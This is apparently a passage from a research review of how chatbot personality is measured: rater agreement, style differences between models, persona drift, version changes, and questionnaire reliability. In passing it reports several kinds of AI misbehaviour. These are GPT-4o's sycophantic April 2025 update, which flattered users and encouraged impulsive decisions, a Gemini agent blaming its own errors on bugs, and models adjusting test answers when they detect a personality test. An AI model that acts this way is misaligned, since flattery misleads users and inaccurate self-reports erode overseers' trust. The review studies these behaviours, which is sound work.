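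The study shows what people ask for when given these eight controls, so it cannot show whether these are the right eight. No task depended on a fact that the chatbot might get wrong. None of the eight sliders controls honesty, although the paper opens with a scene from the film *Interstellar* in which an astronaut checks a robot's honesty setting (90%).

Fifteen participants said that the sliders had little effect. Another found it "annoying how long it took to get the answer". The system prompt may well have caused this, because it required the model to save its full recommendation for the last of the six exchanges, regardless of the slider settings. Trust in the chatbot averaged 3.85 out of 5 afterwards, compared with 3.57 for AI systems in general beforehand. But the two questions measured different things, and no comparison group used a chatbot with a fixed personality, so the difference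 can't be attributed to the sliders.

### Where snark and warmth belong

There is no agreed way to fit the everyday labels from the start of this report into these schemes. The table gives the nearest match in each scheme for "warm", "snarky", "cautious" and "eager to please". The last column uses the Artificial Personality Model, which Dregger and colleagues tested.

| Label | Voice assistants (2020) | Eight sliders (2026) | Artificial Personality Model (2026) |
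|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Social-Entertaining | high Decency or Vibrancy | Agreeableness |
| Snarky | "cheeky" (Social-Entertaining) or "condescending" (Confrontational) | low Decency | aggressive humour |
| Cautious | "discreet", "restrained" (Social-Assisting) | moderate Neuroticism | Honesty, if the chatbot states its limits |
| Eager to please | "agreeable", "willing" (Social-Inclined) | high Subservience | Agreeableness or Machiavellianism |

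Snark is the clearest case, because a snarky remark can be rude or affectionate. In the slider study, "slightly snarky" is the second-lowest level of Decency, one step above open rudeness. Among the voice-assistant words, "cheeky" shares a factor with "warm", which fits the affectionate reading. Several participants in the slider study preferred a rougher style because it was closer to how their friends talked.

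The same cautious answer could make a chatbot look worse under one trait scheme and better under another. Suppose the chatbot tells the user with the tablets that it isn't sure about the interaction and that a pharmacist should check. On the sliders, hedging is a sign of insecurity and so raises Neuroticism. In the Artificial Personality Model, clearly communicating one's limitations is part of Honesty.

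Eagerness to please is close to sycophancy, and the schemes also treat it inconsistently. At the highest level of Subservience, a chatbot "always agrees". In Dregger and colleagues' questionnaire, "The system believes everything the user says" adds to a chatbot's Agreeableness score, but flattering users to force a decision adds to its Machiavellianism score. Machiavellianism is a dimension of manipulation and control that the researchers had not planned for but found in two of their three experiments. A chatbot that accepts a user's mistaken belief about a drug could therefore score as more agreeable, with no warning to someone reading the profile.

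Some trait labels describe tone, while others imply conduct. A reader can judge "warm", "snarky", "playful" and "formal" from the reply itself, but checking "deceitful", "dependable", "sincere" or "eager to please" takes information from outside it. To check "deceitful", the reader would need to know the truth and have some evidence of what information the model had. To check "eager to please", the reader might compare the reply with the answer the same chatbot gave to someone who hoped to hear the opposite.

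Raters do not separate traits that describe tone from traits that describe conduct. In the voice-assistant study, "condescending" and "deceitful" share a factor, as do "gentle" and "sincere". A high score for Approachable therefore mostly reflects tone, even though some of its words describe conduct. "Snarky" describes how a chatbot delivers a correction, not whether it corrects the user when it should.

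### Splitting a rating into parts

If two people disagree about whether a chatbot is warm, one of them may simply be a more generous rater, or the chatbot may suit one of them better. Kenny's social relations model separates these possibilities. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + model effect + rater effect + pairing effect + noise

The *model effect* is how far a chatbot's average rating, across all raters, differs from that of other chatbots. The *rater effect* is how generous a person is to chatbots in general. The *pairing effect* is how much a particular person takes to a particular chatbot, beyond what the first two would predict. In this invented example, three people rate the warmth of three chatbots from 1 to 7:

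| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Omar | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Lena | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Chatbot's average | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Ruth's 6 for Chatbot B is the overall average of 4, plus 1 because Ruth is generous, plus 0 because B is an average chatbot, plus 1 because Ruth particularly likes B. Ruth would say B is the warmest of the three, and Lena would say it is the coldest. Both would be describing their own experience accurately, but neither ranks the chatbots in the order of their average ratings. In a real study, the last 1 might also be noise, and researchers need each person to rate the same chatbot more than once to tell noise from a pairing effect.

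Consensus depends on the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences among chatbots (the model effect). Suppose that warmth ratings have a variance of 1.00, with .10 from differences among chatbots, .30 from differences among raters, and .60 from particular rater-chatbot pairings and noise. A typical chatbot then differs from the average chatbot by about a third of a point (√.10 = .32), while one user's rating typically misses the chatbot's true average by almost a whole point (√.90 = .95). The error is three times as large as the differences the user is trying to detect, and the reliability of a single rating is only .10.

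Averaging over forty users divides the error by √40, which brings it down to .15. The reliability becomes

.10 / (.10 + .90/40) = .82

That is good enough to rank most chatbots. It rises to .87 if the same forty people rate every chatbot, because a generous rater then raises all the scores equally and the .30 no longer affects the comparison. Averaging removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater, so if all forty mistake a gentle tone for sincerity, the average will still be wrong, even though it is reliable.

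### Agreement in recent studies

To measure agreement, a study needs several people to rate the same chatbot, and many studies don't have this. Zou and colleagues gave each of their 500 chatbots a single rater, so nobody can separate that person's generosity from the chatbot's manner. Dregger and colleagues come closer. In their film-recommendation experiment, between 31 and 39 people rated each of five versions of a chatbot. Their published statistics allow a rough estimate of how well individual raters agreed:

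agreement = (*F* − 1) / (*F* + *n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of raters per version, about 34, and *F* compares the spread of the versions' average ratings with the spread that differences among raters alone would produce. The result is the reliability of one person's rating. For aggressive humour, *F* was 65.26, which gives an agreement of .65. The table also includes two qualities from the experiment with fraudulent emails, which had about the same number of raters per version.

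| Quality | One rater | Average of about 34 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive humour, all five versions | .65 | .98 |
| Aggressive humour, without the version designed to show it | .07 | .72 |
| Machine-likeness | .27 | .93 |
| Monotony | .03 | .55 |

The agreement in the first row depends heavily on one chatbot. Four of the versions had similar averages, and the fifth scored far higher. Without the fifth, agreement falls from .65 to .07, as the second row shows, even though the remaining ratings are unchanged. A figure for rater agreement therefore means little without a description of the chatbots. Agreement will be high when researchers include one outrageous persona, but it should be closer to .07 when they compare ordinary assistants. At that level, one person's rating tells you little, but the average of a few dozen is usable.

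Machiavellianism scores in the email experiment also clearly varied with raters' general tendency to see human qualities in machines. That tendency accounted for about 15% of the variation left after the other factors in the analysis. The chatbot's versions differed in how artificial they seemed, but the version accounted for less than 1% and made no reliable difference to the scores, which is reasonable because none of the versions was meant to manipulate anyone. If one of these participants had called the chatbot manipulative, the remark would have been better evidence about the participant than about the chatbot.

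Pairing effects deserve more attention with chatbots than they usually get. A chatbot replies to what each user writes, so two people who use the same model read different text, and some of their disagreement may reflect real differences in how it behaved towards them. Researchers can remove this source of disagreement by showing everyone the same conversation, as Dregger and colleagues did with their customer-service video, but they then learn less about ordinary use. Raters also disagree because their tastes differ. In the slider study, some participants found bluntness friendly and honest, while others found it unpleasant.

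If much of the .60 in the invented example came from lasting pairing effects of this kind, a company that wants to know which of its models the public will find warmest would still need the forty raters, but someone choosing a chatbot to talk to regularly might learn more by spending an evening with each.

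## How stable a chatbot's manner is

Spending an evening with each chatbot is a good way to choose one only if the chatbot behaves the same way a month later. Its manner could change because of chance, the system prompt, the task, the user's writing style, the length of the conversation, or a new model released under the old name. If these factors mattered more than the differences between models, a judgement like "this one is warm" would not describe a lasting trait. The best evidence comes from what models write in open conversation, since their questionnaire answers have stability problems of their own.

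### Measuring differences in manner

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a software toolkit that compares two models' replies to the same prompt. An LLM judge (a language model that rates other models' output) picks the reply that shows more of some trait, such as enthusiasm, or calls a tie. Picking the friendlier of two replies is easier than scoring each one's friendliness consistently across thousands of prompts.

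The toolkit summarises the judge's choices as a number called *strength*, which multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs with a clear winner. Chance agreement is 50% here, so the formula reduces to

strength = (pairs where the model shows more of the trait − pairs where the other model does) / all pairs

Suppose the judge finds one model's reply longer in 400 of 500 pairs, the other's longer in 50, and the rest tied. The strength is (400 − 50) / 500 = .70. The table gives some results for models compared with GPT-4o on 500 prompts.

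| Trait, compared with GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More bold and italic text | .69 | .43 | .11 | −.65 |
| More verbose | .70 | .61 | .07 | −.21 |
| More concise | −.42 | −.41 | −.07 | .34 |
| More personal pronouns | .33 | .61 | .17 | −.07 |

With 500 prompts, a strength within about .09 of zero could easily be due to chance, so Claude Sonnet 4 was hardly distinguishable from GPT-4o in length. Most of the other differences are far too large to be chance. Findeis and colleagues define personality broadly, as any feature that distinguishes a model's replies and isn't a capability, so their definition covers bold text, which few people would call a personality trait. But people use such features as cues to personality. Völkel's participants, for example, took brevity and formality as signs of a conscientious chatbot.

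The toolkit can also compare two versions of one model. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, an experimental version appeared on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' replies and vote for one. Some users noticed that the two versions wrote differently. Findeis and colleagues had no access to the experimental version, so they used replies from it that Chatbot Arena's team had published. They gave the same prompts to the released version and compared the two sets of replies.

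The Arena version was more verbose (.97), used more bold and italics (.96), sounded more enthusiastic (.95), engaged more actively with the user (.95) and used more personal pronouns (.94). It was also less concise (−.75) and less formal (−.37). A strength of .97 means the Arena version was more verbose in at least 97% of pairs. The prompts differed from those used for the table, but these gaps are larger than any that Findeis and colleagues found between GPT-4o and its rivals. Anyone who relied on the leaderboard version to judge the public version's manner would have been badly misled.

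The direction of the difference fits the earlier argument about training on raters' preferences. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 2024, voters favoured replies that were longer (.16) and more confident (.10), and slightly disfavoured those that acknowledged uncertainty (−.05). A model tuned to win such votes would probably look something like the Arena version of Maverick, though this doesn't establish why the two versions differed.

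### Random variation

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The strength figures roughly show how much this randomness and the choice of prompt matter. Ignoring ties, a reader who compared one reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro with one from GPT-4o would find Gemini's more verbose about 85% of the time. The reader would find more bold text in a reply from Claude Sonnet 4 than in one from GPT-4o only about 55% of the time, and would need hundreds of pairs to be confident of the difference.

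In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for each topic. Replies from different models started out close together and gradually separated. When they ran selected debates three times, each debate ended with similar numbers every time. The pattern also remained when they replaced the roles of supporter and opponent with neutral ones.

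Ko and Geiping's score for showing that models end up in different places is weaker evidence. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the model closest to it by the spread of the model's own replies. They treat values above 1 as separation, but the score can't fall below 1, and two models with the same average and spread would score 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.08, while the other seven models scored between 1.50 and 2.39. The repeated runs are better evidence that chance doesn't overwhelm the differences between models.

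### System prompts and personality settings

Zou's chatbots showed that a few adjectives in a system prompt can greatly change how agreeable a model seems. ChatGPT users can now make a milder change from a menu, which offers a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In December 2025, OpenAI added separate controls for qualities such as warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

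OpenAI says that ChatGPT's personality setting changes the style and tone of replies but not what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows. Experiments can test whether a change of tone affects accuracy or safety in practice. If a user with the Friendly setting asks for computer code or a draft email, the result is supposed to suit the request rather than the setting. A new choice of personality also takes effect in existing conversations, and saved memories or custom instructions can override it.

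OpenAI's sample replies mostly support this description. ChatGPT answers yes in every style when asked whether ants farm fungi, and the Cynical version adds that most humans "can't keep a houseplant alive for three weeks". The replies to a more personal question differ in substance. A user whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks whether they are overthinking it. The Professional reply is that they probably are, while the Efficient reply is that nobody can conclude anything without more data. A user might reasonably see the first reply as reassuring and the second as cautious, and attribute both qualities to the model.

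Training a model for a personality setting can also change the model itself. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward for the Nerdy style, which happened to give higher scores to replies that mentioned such creatures.

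The company applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. A quirk that starts in one setting can therefore become part of a model's general manner. OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, yet GPT-5.5, which never offered it, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples in GPT-5.5's training text, and suggests that training on earlier models' output can reinforce such habits.

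### The task and the user

A chatbot should write differently for different tasks, and people reward it for doing so. Findeis and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters preferred concise replies for professional emails (.10) but verbose ones for song lyrics (.20). A user who knows a chatbot only from songwriting may therefore overestimate how wordy it is.

The user's style also affects the replies. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) studied this in tens of thousands of real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. It measured convergence as how much more often a feature appears in replies to messages that contain it than in replies overall. If 30% of all ChatGPT's replies contain a negation such as "not", but 51% of its replies to messages with a negation do, the convergence is .21.

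| Feature (English conversations) | ChatGPT towards users | Users towards ChatGPT | People towards people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words, average | .068 | .035 | .020 to .036 |
| Negations | .213 | .081 | −.005 to .012 |
| Common nouns | .442 | .141 | .103 to .132 |

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to one another, and ChatGPT adapted to its users two to three times as much as they adapted to it. Some of the result for nouns may be due to length, since a long reply has more chances to repeat a user's word. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the figures may not hold for current models. Still, a user who writes informally and finds ChatGPT informal may partly be seeing their own style reflected.

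Some models may consistently adapt more easily than others. When Ko and Geiping paired different models in debates, Claude Haiku kept much of its usual manner, and its partners began to adopt it, including its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. If models adapt to people as they do to each other, two users would agree more about Claude Haiku's personality than about GPT-4.1 nano's.

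### Long conversations

Researchers call a model's gradual move away from its starting character *persona drift*. A persona set by instructions can begin to drift quickly. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found drift within eight rounds of conversation. A likely explanation is that the system prompt stays the same length as the conversation grows, so it has less influence on each new reply.

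A chatbot's default persona can drift too, but the length of a conversation seems to matter less than its subject. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for drift inside three models that anyone can download (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3). They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. The activations varied most with how closely the role resembled an ordinary AI assistant. The team then drew a line, the *assistant axis*, from the average of the roles' activations to those of the model's default persona. A reply's position on this line shows how far the model has moved from its usual character.

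Next, other AI models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to their default persona when discussing coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This pattern was the same across all three models and all three simulated users.

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, not on where the model was before. Technical questions, practical advice and editing kept models near the default, while emotional disclosures and demands that a model reflect on its own nature moved them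 away. Changes that seem to result from a conversation's length may therefore often result from its becoming more personal.

Talking about a hard move to a new city involves the kind of disclosure that draws a model away from its default manner, while a question about a drug interaction keeps it there. The manner that the user with the tablets got to know may therefore change as soon as the subject is medicine.

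Position on the axis is an internal measurement, and the study doesn't establish how much of this drift a reader would notice. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had an LLM judge score each reply from three OpenAI models in ten-turn emotional conversations for qualities including a stable persona and coherence. The averages were between 9.66 and 9.70 out of 10. Either these models drifted little or the judge missed the drift. The models in Ko and Geiping's debates became more distinctive as the conversation went on, which suggests a further possibility, that a model can change a good deal over 20 turns but in a characteristic way.

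### A new model under the same name

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that this was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

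The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the problem, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. These testers' vague impressions were a better guide than users' average preference, because users were reacting to the flattery that was the problem.

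OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did little to announce it. It also said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Someone who used GPT-4o on Saturday 26 April and again the next Saturday would have used two different versions under the same name.

The replacement of GPT-4o in August was much more visible. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. According to its release notes of 7 August, which Willison (2025) quotes, existing conversations would switch to the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Users protested, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o (also quoted in Willison, 2025). Within a week, Altman was promising a warmer personality for GPT-5, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025).

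OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had wanted more time to adapt their work and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It said that this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and the new controls for tone. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found that 27% of them expressed some form of attachment, such as companionship.

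Keeman and Keeman tested the protesters' complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They gave GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini the same 14 emotional conversations, five times each. The average empathy scores were 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 out of 10, with no reliable difference. However, their system prompt told every model to "be warm", which could have hidden the change users complained about. They also tested GPT-5-mini rather than the full-size GPT-5, and scores this close to the maximum leave little room for differences to appear.

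Findeis and colleagues gave no such instruction, and they did find a change. GPT-5 was more concise than GPT-4o and used much less bold and italic text. Shorter, plainer replies could well seem colder even if they expressed as much sympathy. Some of what users missed may have come from their history with GPT-4o rather than from its manner. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that users complained GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had built up with GPT-4o, neither of which a new user of GPT-4o would have had.

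OpenAI has continued to make smaller changes. According to its *Model Release Notes*, on 22 January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational by changing the system prompt. Nineteen days later, it updated the same model to be more measured in tone. Two people who say "ChatGPT" may also mean different models. When GPT-6 arrived in October 2026, most paying users got GPT-6 Sol, while those on the Free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

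### Which differences last

Models have lasting manners, but mostly in narrow ways. They differ consistently in length, formatting and the use of "I" and "you" across hundreds of varied prompts when the version and instructions stay the same. They may also differ consistently in how readily they adopt a conversation partner's style. Users are right to expect these habits to continue next week if the company changes nothing.

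Warmth, formality, humour and snark depend much more on how the chatbot is set up and what the conversation is about. A user can change them from a menu, a company can change them overnight with a system prompt, and a personal conversation may bring out a manner that a technical one doesn't. Models probably differ in their default warmth, as the protests over GPT-4o suggest, but a user may not be seeing the default. If someone chooses ChatGPT's Cynical option and then finds it snarky, the snark is evidence of what that option does, not of the model's default manner.

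Some of a chatbot's manner may carry over from one version to the next. Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* describes 11 models that worked on shared goals over five months, with a group chat and memory files they wrote themselves. Successive Claude models were earnest and kept to the task, while several of OpenAI's were fond of spreadsheets. These observations are informal and deliberately comic, and the setting mattered here too. Once Gemini had filled its memory file with complaints about software bugs, it tended to blame its own misplaced clicks on bugs as well.

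None of these studies varied the model, the setting and the task together, so they don't show how the effects compare in size. Researchers could find out by giving several models the same personality prompts across several tasks and comparing the replies with Feedback Forensics. If GPT-4o remained warmer than GPT-5 under both the Friendly and the Efficient prompts, the difference would come from the models themselves. If the difference disappeared, the protesters had lost a default manner that OpenAI could have restored with a few lines of instructions.

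## What personality questionnaires measure when a model answers them

Having each model rate itself would be a quicker way to compare GPT-4o's warmth with GPT-5's. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports self-ratings on the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire written for people. Averaged over 20 runs, GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored 4.27 out of 5 for agreeableness, and the much older GPT-3.5 scored 4.24. The users who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o may have imagined that it was warmer, or the questionnaire may not measure the difference they noticed.

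### From a statement to a score

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave models one questionnaire item per prompt. One prompt begins with a short biography for the model to adopt, describing someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. The model then rates the statement "I value cooperation over competition" from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). Many other studies leave out the biography and question the assistant directly.

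Researchers can let the model write its answer and find the rating in the text. They have to do this several times because the answer can vary. Or they can look at the probability the model gives each of the five ratings and take the most likely one, which gives the same result every time.

Most inventories include reverse-worded items, for which agreement indicates less of the trait. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is worded forwards and "I keep my cool" is reverse-worded. The scorer subtracts each reverse-worded answer from 6, so a 4 becomes a 2, and then averages all the items for the trait.

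Researchers also have to decide whether to ask each questionnaire item in a new conversation or ask many items in the same one. This choice can change a model's scores by more than a typical difference between two people. It hardly arises with human respondents, because they remember the previous question.

### What the scores have to pass

A psychologist would want four things from these scores before calling them a measure of personality. The first is repeatability, meaning that the same respondent gets about the same score when tested again.

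The second is internal consistency, the degree to which answers to items about the same trait correlate. It is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which in its simplest form is the Spearman-Brown formula with items in place of occasions. With 60 items and an average correlation of only .20, alpha is .94. Anything that pushes all the answers the same way raises alpha, even if it isn't the trait being measured.

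Third, the items should form the expected factors. A quick test is to give the same respondents two different questionnaires. Extraversion on one should correlate strongly with extraversion on the other, and much less with agreeableness or neuroticism.

The last requirement is *measurement invariance*, which means that an item works the same way in different groups. Each answer can be written as

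answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

and the baseline and loading should be the same for both groups. Consider "I leave my belongings around", a reverse-worded item for conscientiousness. A chatbot has no belongings, so it might reasonably answer 1, which the scorer converts to a 5. The chatbot then looks extremely tidy because the item has a different baseline for respondents who own nothing. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, demonstrates a lack of invariance between people and models on a personality test. Its conclusion is that either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if they have it at all.

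### The case for questionnaires

The most thorough defence comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who tested 18 models. The final version of their study, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2025. To get enough variation for the statistics, they combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which produced 1,250 simulated respondents for each model. Every respondent completed the 300-item and 44-item Big Five inventories and 11 questionnaires on related subjects such as aggression and creativity.

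The table shows how well the two Big Five inventories agreed for some of the models. The margin is how far correlations for the same trait exceeded correlations for different traits, and the researchers required a margin of at least .40.

| Model | Same trait on both inventories | Margin over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, before post-training | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | .82 | .39 |
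| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .09 |
| GPT-4o mini | .81 | .38 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 |

Models not trained to follow instructions failed completely. Among those that were, larger ones generally did better. Internal consistency followed a similar pattern. Google's PaLM 62B had alphas between −.55 and .67, while the version trained to follow instructions averaged in the mid to high .90s. The scores also correlated with scores on the other questionnaires much as they do in people. For the larger models, for example, higher agreeableness scores went with lower aggression scores.

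These results are good, but they come from 1,250 characters played by one model. They show that GPT-4o can keep a character's answers coherent across hundreds of separate questions, which the smaller models can't do. Users want to know whether GPT-4o itself has a level of agreeableness that distinguishes it from Claude or Gemini, and these results don't establish that.

The team then tried to set the models' traits through prompts. They used 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to specify nine levels of each trait. For 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested level and the questionnaire score correlated at .80 or higher on average. Flan-PaLM 540B's typical score moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4 between the lowest and highest settings. Setting all five traits at once was harder, and the smallest models' scores varied only within a limited range.

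The earlier checks had only compared questionnaires with one another, so the researchers also looked at ordinary writing. Four models wrote social media updates under the same personality prompts, and a separate program estimated personality from the text. Questionnaire scores correlated .67 with these estimates on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

The comparison with people favors the models, because only the models were instructed to be "extremely" talkative before they filled in the questionnaire and again before they wrote their posts. That instruction could produce the correlation by itself. Requested levels correlated about .77 with the personality in the text. If they correlated .80 to .90 with the questionnaire scores, the instruction alone would produce a correlation of about .62 to .69 between the questionnaire scores and the personality in the text. The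 questionnaire may therefore have added almost nothing to what the researchers already knew from their prompt. The result does show that a prompted trait affects more than questionnaire answers, which matters to a company that writes system prompts.

In Gates Cambridge's *'Personality test' shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Gregory Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable on any questionnaire and then behave aggressively in real tasks, even with the same prompts. He objects to "blindly trusting survey instruments" developed for people, and presents the method as a way to find out which tests can be trusted.

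### Changing the order and the wording

Serapio-García and colleagues presented every item separately, so the order of the questions couldn't matter. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested models under conditions where it could. They introduce a test framework called PERSIST and report over two million answers from more than two dozen models, the largest with over 600 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The models answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

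In the main experiment, the researchers put the items in 250 random orders. For each order, they asked the items one by one in a single conversation, so each model's earlier answers were part of its input. They also removed the randomness from the models' word choice, so any variation in a model's answer to an item came from the order of the items.

Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 to an item in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of √(.1 × .9) = 0.3 for that item. A trait score averages about nine items, so its standard deviation would be only 0.1 if the items varied independently. They may not, because an early answer could influence all the later ones. Still, a shift of 0.1 would be small compared with the differences between people,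 whose agreeableness scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7, though large compared with the differences between models, such as the 0.03 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

Several changes that might have steadied the answers didn't do so reliably:

- Writing out reasoning before each answer generally made the answers more variable, because the models produced different justifications in different runs. In several model families it also made them more confident in each answer.
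- Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the four largest models more consistent but made smaller ones much less so.
- Rewriting items to suit a language model made no reliable difference. "Is depressed, blue", for example, became "Focuses on negative aspects".

The researchers also had another model write 100 paraphrases of each item. In models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing increased the variation beyond what reordering had caused. So some of the large models' apparent stability may have come from familiarity with the exact wording of a well-known test.

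Models differ in how sensitive they are to the order of the questions. *CAPE* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo kept the same profile when the order changed, as people do, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and the small Llama 3.1 8B did not. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023), ChatGPT and Llama 2 got different scores when the answer options were reversed, a change that doesn't affect people's results. According to *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), the multiple-choice test that Lee and colleagues built for language models has much less of this problem, so the problem comes partly from the questionnaires.

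Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. This goes further than their evidence, which consists of questionnaire answers that they acknowledge may not reflect how a model behaves. Feedback Forensics found differences in length, formatting and pronouns that persisted across hundreds of unrelated prompts. A model's writing style could easily stay consistent even when its self-ratings vary.

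### Agreeing with everything

A model can also give perfectly consistent answers that don't depend on the questions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models the same 300-item inventory that Serapio-García's team had used. Five of the models answered every item with the same number. A retest would have shown excellent repeatability, even though these models gave the same rating to worrying about things as to keeping their cool.

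Psychologists call a tendency to agree regardless of content *acquiescence*, or yes-saying. Reverse-worded items can reveal it. Suppose that a respondent's true level of neuroticism is *T* on the five-point scale, and that yes-saying adds *B* to every answer. Ignoring noise, the average answers are

forward-worded items = *T* + *B*

reverse-worded items = 6 − *T* + *B*

A hypothetical model averages 3.9 on items like "I worry about things" and 3.5 on items like "I keep my cool". Adding the two equations gives 7.4 = 6 + 2*B*, so *B* is 0.7 and *T* is 3.9 − 0.7 = 3.2, close to the middle of the scale. A researcher could make this model look anxious by using only forward-worded items, which would give it a score of 3.9, or calm by using only reverse-worded items, which would give it 6 − 3.5 = 2.5.

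The same reasoning can be used to test a whole group of respondents. The correlation between agreement with the worried items and agreement with the calm ones will be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positive if they differ mainly in yes-saying. For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 among 20,993 people and +.68 among the 56 models. The other four traits showed the same pattern, with correlations between −.69 and −.75 for people and between +.61 and +.81 for models. Meyer and colleagues estimate that response bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% between people.

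Some models leaned towards disagreement instead, so sycophancy can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also found the problem outside personality tests. In some risk-taking tasks, a model that prefers the option labelled "B" will look adventurous if B is usually the gamble. Across 29 scales and tasks, the apparent reliability of the models' answers depended almost entirely on how many items had opposite answers favoured by the bias and the trait.

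The 81 to 90% range should be read with care, because 46 of the models were open ones with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, far smaller than the systems behind the main chatbots. The ten commercial models were less biased, and their bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness was about that of a typical person. Bias can also account for a large share of the variation because the models' true trait levels differ little. If those levels had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the bias had one of 0.3, bias would account for 90% of the variation, even though neither standard deviation is very large. Post-training that gives every assistant much the same character would reduce the trait differences and so increase the share due to bias.

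These results don't contradict those of Serapio-García and colleagues. When one capable model plays a thousand characters, the questionnaire detects the large differences between them. But when many models answer as themselves, their scores mix small differences in traits with large differences in answering habits. A ranking of chatbots by agreeableness compares models in this second way, so it is much less trustworthy than a comparison of characters played by one model.

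### Answering to make a good impression

People also adjust their answers to look good, and models do something similar when they can detect that they are taking a personality test. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches and started a new conversation for each one. GPT-4's scores depended heavily on batch size.

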